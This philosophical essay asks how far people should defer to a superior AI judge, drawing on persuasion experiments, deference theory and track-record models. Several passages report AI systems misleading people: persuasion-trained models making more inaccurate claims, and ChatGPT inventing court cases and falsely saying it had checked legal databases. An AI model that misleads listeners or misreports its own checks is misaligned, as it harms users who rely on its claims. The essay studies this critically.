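A source can also say false things because it has an aim other than informing us. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what happens when that aim is persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation to measure how much the model had changed participants' views.

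The researchers varied which model people talked to, what strategy it used and whether it had extra training in persuasion. The most successful strategy, supplying as many facts as possible, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

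The team then used a language model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models had made. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81 per cent of the claims as more accurate than not, but accuracy usually fell where persuasiveness rose. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 followed the fact-heavy strategy, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it followed other strategies. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from the previous August, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

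Extra training had a similar but smaller effect. A second model, trained to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most, chose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made the openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, false claims did not add to a model's effect once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. More likely, a model that has to supply many facts quickly gets more of them wrong. If so, rewarding M for convincing people could lead it to mislead them, even if nobody asked it to lie.

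### Why being convincing is not evidence

If M could out-argue every human expert, its admirers might take that as a sign that it was right. AI models can already win contests of this kind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models compete with human persuaders across 18,978 typed conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the models still moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more. Even after the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, it beat them by about 4 points.

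The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and limited its messages to about the same length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved (R² = 0.89) better than the number of accurate claims did (R² = 0.75).

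Listeners were hardly more likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

Winning such a contest is poor evidence of truth if M can convince people of falsehoods almost as easily. Suppose M convinces 80 per cent of listeners when a claim is true and 70 per cent when it is false. The ratio is about 1.14, so a listener who began at even odds and found M convincing should end up about 53 per cent confident. As M gets better at arguing for whatever position it is given, the two percentages move closer together and being convinced becomes even weaker evidence. In both of these studies, the researchers chose which position the models would defend.

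A person can still learn from an argument if they can check its steps and look up its facts, and true positions often have more good evidence behind them. But a listener following 37 claims in 15 minutes usually isn't checking them.

These results come from paid volunteers in written conversations with strangers, so they may not hold in other settings. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the AI influenced actions as well as opinions. In a separate experiment, people had £1 that they could keep or give to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7. The size of the donations does not show whether the AI told donors the truth about the charity.

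### Whether language models care about truth

Neither persuasion study established what the models believed, so their false claims may not have been lies. Some philosophers think lying is the wrong description anyway. Harry Frankfurt argued in his essay "On Bullshit" that there is a third possibility besides honesty and lying. A liar keeps track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter pays no attention to it. For example, a visiting politician might announce that the people make this town so wonderful, without knowing or caring whether the town owes its success to a nearby mine.

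In 2024 Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in "ChatGPT is bullshit" that language models are like this politician. Fisher (2024) explains in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that Hicks and his colleagues count a speaker as indifferent to the truth if the speaker has no attitude towards it. A program without a mind has no attitudes, so everything it produces is at least "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, which a mindless program could not have.

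Fisher replies that this argument proves too much, because if a model has no mind, it is also doubtful that it says anything, just as the wind in the trees does not say "shh". She prefers a definition that applies to machines directly, on which a system bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. By this definition, language models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. It described the accident in detail, including Major's good-natured smile as he climbed out. A month later, it answered the same question by pointing out that there was no record of such an event. She does not know what had changed, but the second answer is what one would expect from a system that checks whether its answers are true.

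Magnus argues that a chatbot models only what people write, not the world they write about, so it cannot be concerned with the truth. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing. In Magnus's view, an instruction to answer truthfully just gives the system more words to continue from.

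This overstates what the facts about training can establish, since the orbit networks show that a system trained only to predict can still model what its data describe. The fact-checking in the 2025 persuasion study also supports Fisher, because a language model with web search assessed whether claims were true, much as professional checkers would. Whether a chatbot does anything similar before it answers depends on how its makers have built and trained it. But Magnus is right that a source's assurance of its own honesty is weak evidence, since an insincere or indifferent source could also give it.

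The experiments on lying also seem to conflict with the charge that models are indifferent to the truth. A model that gives the same correct answer to several neutral questions and then contradicts it in a press statement appears to distinguish true from false. A defender of Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that the model writes what usually appears in each kind of text, without regard to truth in either case. This dispute affects whether we should blame the model, but it matters less to readers of the press statement, who are misled either way.

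### Why an instrument might not need sincerity

Moti Mizrahi argued in 2025 that systems are not epistemic authorities if they are indifferent to truth or cannot be held accountable. Accountability might matter because patients who know that a doctor can lose her licence for lying have some reason to expect the truth from her, while a program has no licence to lose. But accountability is imperfect evidence of honesty, since Larry Nassar had a medical licence and abused patients for years. And even where a program can't be held accountable for its output, the company that sells it often can.

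The strongest reply to both arguments is that we rely on instruments all the time without asking whether they are sincere. A thermometer has no concern for truth, and nobody can hold it to account, but its reading is a good reason to believe the room is cold. Magnus himself believes an online shop when its website lists a product as out of stock. Whether to believe such sources depends on how often their output is right. Testers who score the answers a machine gives don't need separate evidence of its knowledge and its honesty, because a failure of either would lower the score.

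Test results are a reason to rely on a machine as long as it behaves in use as it did in the test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software had no beliefs and so could not be insincere, but people at the company intended the test results to mislead. Relying on an instrument can therefore mean relying on the sincerity of whoever built it.

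Chatbots are also much harder to test than thermometers. As Magnus points out, a chatbot's accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and its makers may alter it between conversations. People's preferences do not affect a thermometer's reading, but the models that Ren and colleagues tested often changed their answers when the truth was unwelcome. The comparison with instruments also cannot support M's denial that life has a purpose, because we have no correct answers to score M against. A listener would need some other reason to think that M knows whether life has a purpose, and a further reason to think that it is telling us what it knows.

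## How far to defer to a better judge

It seems obvious that you should believe a source that is right more often than you are and says what it thinks. The sixth claim, that we should believe what M says, leaves open how far to defer. You could replace your own opinion with M's, or you could treat M's opinion as one weighty piece of evidence and consider it alongside your own reasons.

Bostrom's principle that we should defer to a superintelligence "whenever feasible" is broad, though he claims only that its beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics. He was thinking of people who have to choose the goals of a powerful machine. They may not know what they really want or what is right, and the machine could do some of that thinking for them. *Principle of epistemic deference*, an entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, calls it a heuristic, or rule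 of thumb, which seems fair given the words "probably" and "on most topics".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, describes a property that would justify deferring even further. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient, relative to you and within some domain, if you cannot predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. A superintelligence might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10 per cent too high, because it could use the same reasoning to correct it. Arbital compares this with the prices of heavily traded shares. The market is often wrong, but anyone who claims to predict 10 per cent changes in large American companies' share prices a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken.

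M is efficient if nothing you know, including M's estimate, tells you whether that estimate is too high or too low. Your own best estimate then has to be the same as M's, so you would defer completely. But it is hard to establish that M is efficient. Anyone who has learned the ring attack can predict one of KataGo's mistakes, even though its moves may look flawless to an ordinary Go player. Arbital denies that companies are efficient, partly because outsiders who can see a firm's mistake often have no way to profit from correcting it, so the mistake can last for years. An error in M could also last until M or its makers found it.

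### The track-record argument

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) contains the best-known philosophical case for complete deference. According to her preemption thesis, when an authority believes something, that gives you a reason to believe it which replaces your other reasons on the question. She argues that you are entitled to treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself.

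Her main argument, adapted from Joseph Raz's account of authority, concerns track records. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions, and either answer to each is equally likely beforehand. An authority answers 90 correctly and you answer 70, and your mistakes are independent of the authority's. On average, you will agree on 66 questions and disagree on 34. The authority will be right about 27 of those 34, and you will be right about seven. If you always adopt the authority's answer, you will get 90 right. If you keep your own answer in a random half of the disagreements, you will get 80 right, so mixing the two judgements in this way makes you less accurate than following the authority.

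Lackey has suggested that you can do better by deferring except when you are certain that the authority is wrong. This works only if you are right more than half the time when you feel certain. The philosopher Sofia Ellinor Bokros, whose model of deference Lange cites, replies that you would then be the better judge of those questions, so the authority would not be an authority for you on them. Her reply protects the argument, but partly by how it defines an authority. You may not know in advance which questions these are, and it would still be useful to find out.

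Arnon Keren instead proposes suspending judgement when you disagree. In the example, you would then hold three false beliefs instead of ten, but you would give up 27 true ones. That is worthwhile only if a false belief is nearly four times as bad as a true belief is good. This might be so for someone deciding whether a bridge is safe, but probably not for someone who just wants to know the names of birds.

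### What your own judgement adds

You can use the track-record argument to decide whose answer to choose, but how confident you should be in that answer also depends on your own judgement. When the authority answers "yes", the odds in favour of yes become 9 to 1. If you agree with her, you multiply those odds by 7/3, the ratio of your right answers to your wrong ones, and they rise to 21 to 1, a probability of 0.95. If you disagree, you divide by 7/3, and they fall to 27 to 7, a probability of 0.79. Under complete preemption, you would ignore your own answer and be 90 per cent confident either way.

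In a typical dispute with a single authority, this difference will not change which answer you think more likely, but it can change what you should do. Suppose an operation is worth its risks only if the diagnosis is at least 85 per cent likely to be correct. You should go ahead if your own judgement supports the surgeon's, and ask for another test if it doesn't. Someone who preempts, and so relies on the surgeon's judgement alone, would go ahead in both cases. Averaged over all the questions, taking your own judgement into account improves your probabilities only slightly, reducing their mean squared error from 0.090 to about 0.084.

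Several weaker judges can outweigh a stronger one. If three people who are each right 70 per cent of the time independently reject the authority's answer, their combined ratio is (7/3)³, or about 12.7, against her ratio of 9, and the probability that she is right falls to 0.41. Nine such people voting by majority are right about 90 per cent of the time, as often as she is, and eleven are right about 92 per cent of the time.

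These figures depend on the judges making their mistakes independently. Nine people who all read the same misleading article are little more reliable than one, and so are nine copies of the same AI model. Your own judgement also loses its independence if you form it after hearing the authority's, so it helps to write down your answer first.

### When your dissent adds nothing

Preemption is right when the authority has already made full use of your evidence. Suppose you think your rash points to measles, but a doctor considers it together with your blood test and says that measles is 10 per cent likely. If she has weighed both correctly, her figure already takes the rash into account, and raising your confidence above 10 per cent because of the rash would count it twice.

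A doctor who only says "it isn't measles" leaves more room for your evidence, because she hasn't told you how close the decision was. Suppose 70 per cent of her cases are clear and she gets 99 per cent of those right, while the rest are hard and she gets 69 per cent of those right. Her overall record is then 90 per cent. If your rash shows that yours is one of the hard cases, you should be only 69 per cent confident in her verdict, even though she took the rash into account.

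Sharing evidence also doesn't prevent mistakes. If you and an accountant add up the same column of figures and get different totals, your disagreement is a reason to add it up again.

You may also know something the authority doesn't. The philosopher Katherine Dormandy gives the example of a botanist who identifies some purple flowers without knowing that you have sprayed them with paint. The philosopher Adam Elga proposes that in such cases you should believe what the expert would believe if she also had your evidence. That is easy to work out with the paint, but other cases take expertise. In an example from Bokros, an amateur detective finds a clue that seems to incriminate one suspect while the chief inspector suspects another. But the clue might strengthen the case against the inspector's suspect when combined with police files the amateur has never seen. The amateur should give the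 inspector the clue and see whether she changes her mind.

### Experts who are unsure of themselves

Philosophers who study deference mathematically usually begin with a simple principle. If P stands for your probabilities and p for any statement, then

P(p | the expert's credence in p is x) = x

The vertical bar means "given that", and a credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. If you defer in this way to a weather forecaster and learn that she is 80 per cent confident of rain, you become 80 per cent confident too. This rule is one of a family called Reflection principles.

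Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deference Done Better* why the rule fails for "modest" experts, who are not certain that their opinions are the ones to defer to. Suppose one of two doctors, Ana and Ben, is the better judge, and you think it equally likely to be either. Ana is 90 per cent confident that she is the better judge, and Ben is 80 per cent confident that he is. Let "the expert" mean whichever of them is better. You learn that the expert is 90 per cent confident that Ana is the better judge. Only Ana holds that opinion, so she must be the expert and you should be certain of it, but following the rule would leave you only 90 per cent confident.

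The same problem arises with every modest expert. She is unsure which opinions are the expert's, so when you learn exactly what the expert thinks, you learn something she is unsure of. Some philosophers have therefore proposed that you adopt the opinions she would have if she learned it too. Ana would then become certain that she was the better judge, just as you did.

Dorst and colleagues show that this repair is too weak. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben are each 80 per cent confident that the other is the better judge. Whichever of them is better would then bet on the wrong person. But if Ana learned that she was the expert, she would again become certain of it, and the same is true of Ben. The repaired principle therefore still counts you as deferring to the expert, even though you know that the expert's actual opinion favours the wrong answer.

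Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to an expert means preferring to have any decision made for you using the expert's opinions, which they compare to giving someone power of attorney. When Ana and Ben are each confident in themselves, you should prefer to let the better one bet for you, because that person's opinion will be closer to the truth than your even odds. When each is confident in the other, you should make the bet yourself.

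This preference turns out to be equivalent to a condition called total trust. Take any quantity X, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and any threshold t. You totally trust an expert if

E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where E stands for your own estimate. In other words, if you learn that the expert's estimate is at least 10 millimetres, yours should also be at least 10 millimetres. The condition does not require you to match the expert's figure, which is why an expert can satisfy it while doubting herself.

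### Accuracy on one test

Dorst and colleagues prove a precise version of the intuitive idea that you trust an expert's decisions because the expert's opinions are more accurate than yours. You totally trust an expert about a quantity if and only if you expect the expert's estimate of it to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. (If you are sure that the two estimates are the same, they tie.) They count a measure as reasonable if everyone expects their own estimate to score better on it than any other particular figure. Without this condition, people could improve their expected scores by reporting estimates they did not believe.

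One of their examples, adapted here to illnesses, shows why the word "every" is essential. You think a patient has a 40 per cent chance of having flu, a 10 per cent chance of having pneumonia and a 50 per cent chance of having a cold. If the patient has a cold, a diagnostic program gives the same probabilities as you. If not, it rules out a cold and puts flu at 90 per cent and pneumonia at 10. You expect the program's average squared error on flu to be 0.165, compared with 0.24 for your own. You also expect it to do at least as well as you on every other question about which of the three illnesses the patient has.

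Even so, once the program has ruled out a cold, you would put the chance of flu at only 80 per cent, because flu was four times as likely as pneumonia. The program is therefore overconfident. If a drug is worth giving only when flu is at least 85 per cent likely, the program would give it to every patient without a cold, and you would expect this to do more harm than good. You should make this decision yourself, even though the program beats you on the test. Similarly, a company's report that M scored better than doctors on one test does not establish that doctors should let M make every treatment decision.

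You can totally trust an expert on a subject, preferring her opinions to your own as a guide to action, and still sometimes have reason to correct them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 100 per cent chance of rain on ten days and it rains on all of them, gives 80 per cent on another ten and it rains on seven, and gives zero on 20 more, which all stay dry. You would do better to plan by her forecasts than by the average chance of rain over the 40 days, which is 42.5 per cent. But when she says 80 per cent, you should put the chance of rain at 70 per cent.

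### Objections to giving up your own reasons

People often agree with an authority before they know what the authority thinks. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that preemption has strange results in such cases. Suppose a student proves a theorem and then learns that her teacher believes it, perhaps on the basis of the same proof. Under preemption, she should stop believing the theorem because of her proof and believe it because her teacher does. Jäger calls this approach "Hobbesian" and recommends a "Socratic" one, in which an authority also helps us see how much weight each of our own reasons deserves. The student then has a true belief and a better understanding of why it is true.

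Dormandy argues that preemption also makes beliefs less secure. If you have read about alpine flowers and a botanist on a hike confirms your identification, your belief has two supports. If you instead rely on her word alone and she turns out to be a fraud, you may no longer remember what you read. Dormandy therefore recommends keeping your own reasons that support the authority's view. But she thinks your reasons against it lose all their force, because the authority has presumably considered them already.

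Treating the two kinds of reason so differently is hard to justify. If the authority has already considered your reasons against her view, she has probably considered your reasons for it as well. In the 100-question example, someone who raised their confidence to 95 per cent when they agreed with the authority, but left it at 90 per cent when they disagreed, would be about 94 per cent confident on average but right only 90 per cent of the time. Dormandy's point about security is better, because it is sensible to remember your own reasons in case the authority fails, even when they should not make you more confident now.

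Lackey raises a different objection, using the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills. If the doctor's verdict replaces all your own reasons on the question, you seem to have no way left to recognise that the advice is absurd. Lackey also worries about people whose community teaches them to trust the wrong authorities. If they set aside their own reasons whenever those authorities speak, they may never discover that their trust is misplaced.

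Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a revised form of preemption against such criticisms. On their account, learning that a better judge has considered a question defeats your own reasons on it, much as learning that a tie is lit by a green lamp defeats your reason for thinking the tie is green. You should no longer use those reasons to answer that question, but you can still use them on others, including whether this person really is a better judge. Bokros adds that you must either accept the verdict or stop regarding the person as an authority on it. If you were 99 per cent sure that the doctor knew better than you, but 99.9999 per cent sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills, you should give up the first belief.

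The total evidence view reaches the same result more directly. Suppose that before seeing the doctor, you thought such a dose had one chance in a million of being right, and that she answers yes-or-no questions about doses correctly 99 per cent of the time. Her advice multiplies the odds by 99, so the chance that she is right is still only about one in 10,000. The example of the 100 questions started from even odds, which hid the effect of prior knowledge. Constantin and Grundmann can avoid absurd deference too, but only by letting your opinion of the advice affect your opinion of the adviser. On either view, whether someone in a bad community should defer to its leaders depends on whether they know anything that counts against those leaders, and neither view can provide that knowledge.

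### Uncertainty about who the authority is

So far the person who defers has mostly known who the better judge is. In practice nobody is completely certain of this. Bokros proposes a formula for such cases. If the other person has a credence of x, you have a credence of s, and you think there is a probability q that the other person is the better judge, your new credence should be

qx + (1 − q)s

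Suppose a doctor is 90 per cent confident in a diagnosis that you had thought only 20 per cent likely. If you are 95 per cent sure that she is the better judge, you should end up 86.5 per cent confident in the diagnosis, but if you are only 70 per cent sure, you should end up 69 per cent confident. Your earlier opinion drops out completely, as preemption requires, only if you are certain that she is the better judge.

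Bokros starts from a sympathetic version of the track-record argument but concludes that uncertainty about who is an authority makes the total evidence view right in the great majority of cases. A defender of preemption could reply that the thesis only concerns people you already recognise as authorities. But if recognising one takes complete certainty, the thesis will hardly ever apply. Still, the two views often differ little in practice, since Bokros thinks we should usually be so confident in an expert's better judgement that our own earlier opinions barely count.

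Bokros acknowledges that the formula assumes you have no evidence that the other person lacks. An average of 70 and 90 per cent can never exceed 90, but when two independent judges who are right 70 and 90 per cent of the time agree, you should be 95 per cent confident. Your opinion can matter because it may contain information that the authority doesn't have or because you may have chosen the wrong authority, and the formula deals only with the second reason.

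### Lange's rule for machines

Lange worries that preemption would be especially risky with AI. If a system is usually right, people may assume that it has already considered their reasons, even though it may never have received the relevant facts. It may also give no warning that a question is beyond its competence, whereas a human expert may hesitate or contradict herself. And if the system gives a verdict without explaining it, a doctor who sets aside her own reasons has no others to replace them.

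He therefore proposes a total evidence view for AI, on which a system's output adds to the user's reasons without replacing them. His rule is more specific. Users should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
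4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

"Otherwise", the rule continues, the user defers.

This default looks a lot like preemption. If none of the four conditions applies, the user believes what the system says, and any reasons the system has already considered make no difference. The first two conditions concern whether the system is an authority on the question, which a defender of preemption would also want to know. The third is the familiar problem of rival experts. If two independent systems that are each right 90 per cent of the time disagree, each answer is as likely as it was before anyone asked. The fourth describes the main kind of case in which following the authority wastes information, as Bokros also recognises with the amateur detective.

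How much Lange's view differs from preemption therefore depends on how he applies the fourth condition. If any independent opinion counts, the condition will cover nearly every question the user has thought about and the default will seldom apply, whereas the default will govern most cases if only important new facts count. Simply withholding deference would also often be a mistake. In the example of the 100 questions, a user who disagrees with the authority has information that the authority lacks, but should still think the authority 79 per cent likely to be right. It is better to combine the two opinions, or to give the system the missing facts and ask again. Lange mentions both options, and his view would be clearer if the rule itself required them.

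He has a stronger reason for keeping users involved. Doctors who always accept a system's verdict may lose the skills they need to notice when it is wrong. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman raise a similar concern about practical wisdom, the ability to make good decisions about how to live, which they think people develop only by using it. Neither point shows that your own opinion makes today's answer more accurate. But if doctors stop practising diagnosis, in ten years their opinions may be right 55 per cent of the time instead of 70, and a second opinion will be much less useful. A hospital might reasonably ask doctors to make their own diagnosis first, even if the system's is usually better.

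Lange would also require a system to show sustained accuracy in its domain, undergo continuing checks and give users a way to detect when one of his four conditions applies. Programs that read medical scans can come close to meeting these requirements if they have passed rigorous clinical trials and their makers let doctors question unusual results.

### What Bostrom's principle needs

Bostrom's premise is that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely than ours to be true. On its own, this supports choosing M's answer over yours when you disagree about an evenly balanced question and nobody knows anything else. Adopting M's exact degree of confidence is justified only if M has used all your evidence and weighed it so well that nothing you know would improve its estimate. This is Yudkowsky's efficiency, or something close to it. M must also tell you what it believes, and you must be right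 to regard it as the better judge.

It also matters whether Bostrom's "ours" refers to individuals or to groups. M could be more reliable than any single living person and still do worse than a group whose members make their mistakes independently, just as the eleven judges did better than an authority who was more reliable than each of them. If M had everything those people knew and had used it well, their disagreement would no longer count against its judgment. Bostrom could fairly assume this about a true superintelligence, but people would have to show it for any actual machine.

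"Whenever feasible" then covers many different cases. It is feasible to defer to M about a protein's structure if M has a long record of correct predictions and has seen the laboratory's data. Bostrom had in mind the choice of a machine's goals, where the premise that M is more likely than we are to be right is itself in doubt. M could be right far more often than we are on most topics but not on ethics, and we cannot tell from a principle about most topics whether ethics is an exception.

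## How to recognise a better judge without being one

Advice about how far to defer helps only people who already know who the better judge is. The seventh claim, that we can recognise M as a better judge, faces a problem that Plato described in the *Charmides*. Critias, one of the speakers, suggests that one kind of wisdom is knowing what you and other people know and don't know. Socrates asks whether someone with this wisdom could tell a real doctor from an impostor. They would have to question the supposed doctor about health and disease. But they would need to know medicine themselves to judge whether the answers were true and the treatment right, so it seems that only another doctor could tell.

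Socrates' argument assumes that we can test an expert only by judging her work as another expert would. But patients who can't assess a doctor's theory of fevers can often see who recovers.

### What a novice can go on

Goldman's 2001 article "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" considers a novice who hears two supposed experts disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

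1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. whether other experts agree with them
3. what people who are qualified to assess experts think of them, including credentials such as degrees
4. their interests and biases
5. their track records

Arguments are much weaker evidence of expertise when they come from an AI system than when they come from a person. Goldman thought that novices, who often can't follow an expert's reasoning, might still notice which expert dealt better with the other side's objections. He also warned that a quick, smooth reply may only show a polished style. Chatbots reply faster than any person, and in the persuasion experiments they beat champion debaters while defending whichever position the researchers chose.

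Credentials are also weaker evidence of a model's judgment than of a person's. A doctor with a medical degree has passed her exams and treated people for years while senior doctors watched. A model that passes the same exams has not had that supervised practice. Independent testers can give a model something like a credential, but it is only as reliable as their tests.

A novice can still examine interests, at least those of the company behind the system. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), by the mathematician Melissa Lee, points out that impressive mathematical results could help OpenAI before its planned stock market launch. That is a good reason to want someone else to check the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

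Track records are the most reliable way for a novice to recognise a better judge. A hospital can test a program on 10,000 old scans with known diagnoses, and can show it the same scan twice to see whether it gives the same answer, which would be hard to do with a doctor. Goldman uses the example of an eclipse. Most people can't tell whether an astronomer's prediction is right when she makes it, but anyone can check it by looking at the sky on the day.

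A good record isn't enough to establish an expert's authority on a particular question. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* points out that she has that authority only if her belief about the question is well founded. For example, a surgeon with an excellent record may have formed an opinion about your case without looking at your scan.

### Reasoning on display

Many chatbots show users some reasoning along with their answers, drawn from the chain of thought, the text a model generates before its final answer and uses to produce it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, from November 2026, argues that showing this reasoning encourages people to credit chatbots with superior knowledge. Phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the program seem to think, and because computers have a reputation for precision, people may assume that it thinks better than they do. They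 may then rely on it for tasks it hasn't been tested on. Yet the displayed steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, and users often see only a summary.

The paper makes an argument and presents no new data. It calls the evidence from general use "largely anecdotal" and doesn't claim that displayed reasoning always increases deference. Most of the studies it cites are about medicine, and many concern explanations other than displayed reasoning. In one study, some participants who saw an explanation that conflicted with known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made laypeople more inclined to rely on the program uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its mistakes.

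Researchers could test the argument directly by giving two groups the same right and wrong answers, one with the displayed reasoning and one without, and counting how many wrong answers each group accepted. The paper also recommends discouraging people from asking models for their reasons at all. That goes too far for mathematics, where a reader who can follow the steps can find the mistake.

### When everyone follows the best record

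Track records can mislead a community even when they are complete, accurate and public. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model of scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. There are six possible answers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, revises her opinion, and can see how well the others' opinions have predicted the tosses so far.

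The scientists differ in how accurately they interpret their own tosses, how much weight they give to others' opinions, and how many they consult. In a community of 30, a scientist who consults a fifth of her colleagues takes the average opinion of the six with the best records. She hears their opinions but not which tosses they saw.

Huang compared this community with one whose members ranked one another but formed their opinions alone. Over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the scientists who listened to the best performers were less accurate on average than those who worked alone. They were also worse at recognising expertise, because there was a much weaker link between how sought-after a scientist was and how accurate she was.

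Early track records can reflect luck. If a coin's first three tosses all land heads, the scientist who most overestimated the chance of heads has the best record. Others then move towards her opinion, and her mistake spreads. As opinions become more alike, track records become less useful for telling people apart. Suppose the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and one scientist puts the chance at 70 per cent and another at 72. It would take about 8,400 tosses for the expected gap between their average scores to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

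Listening made the scientists much more accurate when they ignored one another's opinions for the first 50 rounds. The improvement was smaller when half of them consulted colleagues at random, which reduced the influence of the early leaders. Huang doubts that real scientists can easily do either, because experiments are expensive, so good records take a long time to build up, and no scientist gains individually by consulting people with poor records.

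In the model, track records soon identified the most accurate scientists in the community whose members worked alone. The damage came from relying on short records and from copying, which removed the differences that the records were supposed to measure. With a machine, people can easily avoid the first problem wherever there are plenty of settled questions, by scoring it on thousands of them before anyone relies on it. Copying is harder to prevent. If most researchers adopt M's opinions after its early successes, few will have independent opinions that might expose its mistakes.

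Douven and Kriegeskorte (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*. Using a large set of probability judgements made by real people, they simulated communities whose members begin without knowing who the experts are. The members learned to defer to better performers, gradually giving more weight to those who outperformed them. This happened whether they learned only from their own experience or also shared information about reputations, but sharing made them settle on whom to trust sooner.

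The difference may come from how quickly trust grows. Huang discusses a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman in which communities also learn whom to trust, but each success increases trust only slightly, so early luck does less harm. This may also explain Douven and Kriegeskorte's result, since learning is gradual in their model too. But Huang's model suggests that a community that shares reputations should be careful not to settle too soon on whom to trust. In all these models, people can recognise a better judge without sharing her skill because they can see who turns out to be right.

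### Why a source cannot certify itself

Asking M whether its own answers are right doesn't test them, even if nobody else can tell. Just as checking a thermometer against its own reading can never reveal an error, M will mark all its past answers correct if it judges them by what it still believes, whether or not they are right.

M could also say that it is reliable, but unreliable sources say so too. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians tested AI models on ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, publicly available systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts reviewed them. The systems' confidence therefore did little to show which proofs were correct.

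A source's own answers can show that it is unreliable more easily than they can show that it is reliable. If M's answers about whether a drug is safe differ between Monday and Tuesday, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, both may be wrong. Similarly, in standard logic, an inconsistent formal system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent, so a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reason to trust it.

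M's defenders could reply that people are in the same position. The philosopher William Alston argued that we can't show that our senses are reliable without relying on them, as when we look again to check what we saw. That is true, but we can choose whether to use M, whereas we have to use our senses. We can also test M with our senses and reasoning, as the mathematicians did when they read the ten proofs.

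### Checking instead of trusting

The mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a famous demonstration of checking at a meeting in New York in 1903. According to the usual story, he silently multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on the blackboard and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is 2⁶⁷ − 1. Mathematicians had known since 1876 that this number was not prime, but nobody had found its factors. Cole later said that finding them had taken him "three years of Sundays", but anyone in the audience who could do long multiplication could check his answer in a few minutes.

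Cole's audience could check his multiplication without deciding whether he was clever or honest. Socrates' problem does not arise for questions like this, because people who could never have found the answer can still recognise it. But checking the multiplication is not deferring to Cole, and the check covers only those factors.

People relied on programs to check the Riemann proof, so they still had to trust the programs. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the programs have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. People also have to trust whatever checked those formal proofs, so it helps that several independent programs agreed.

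### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related problems. Some came with proofs in Lean. By late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

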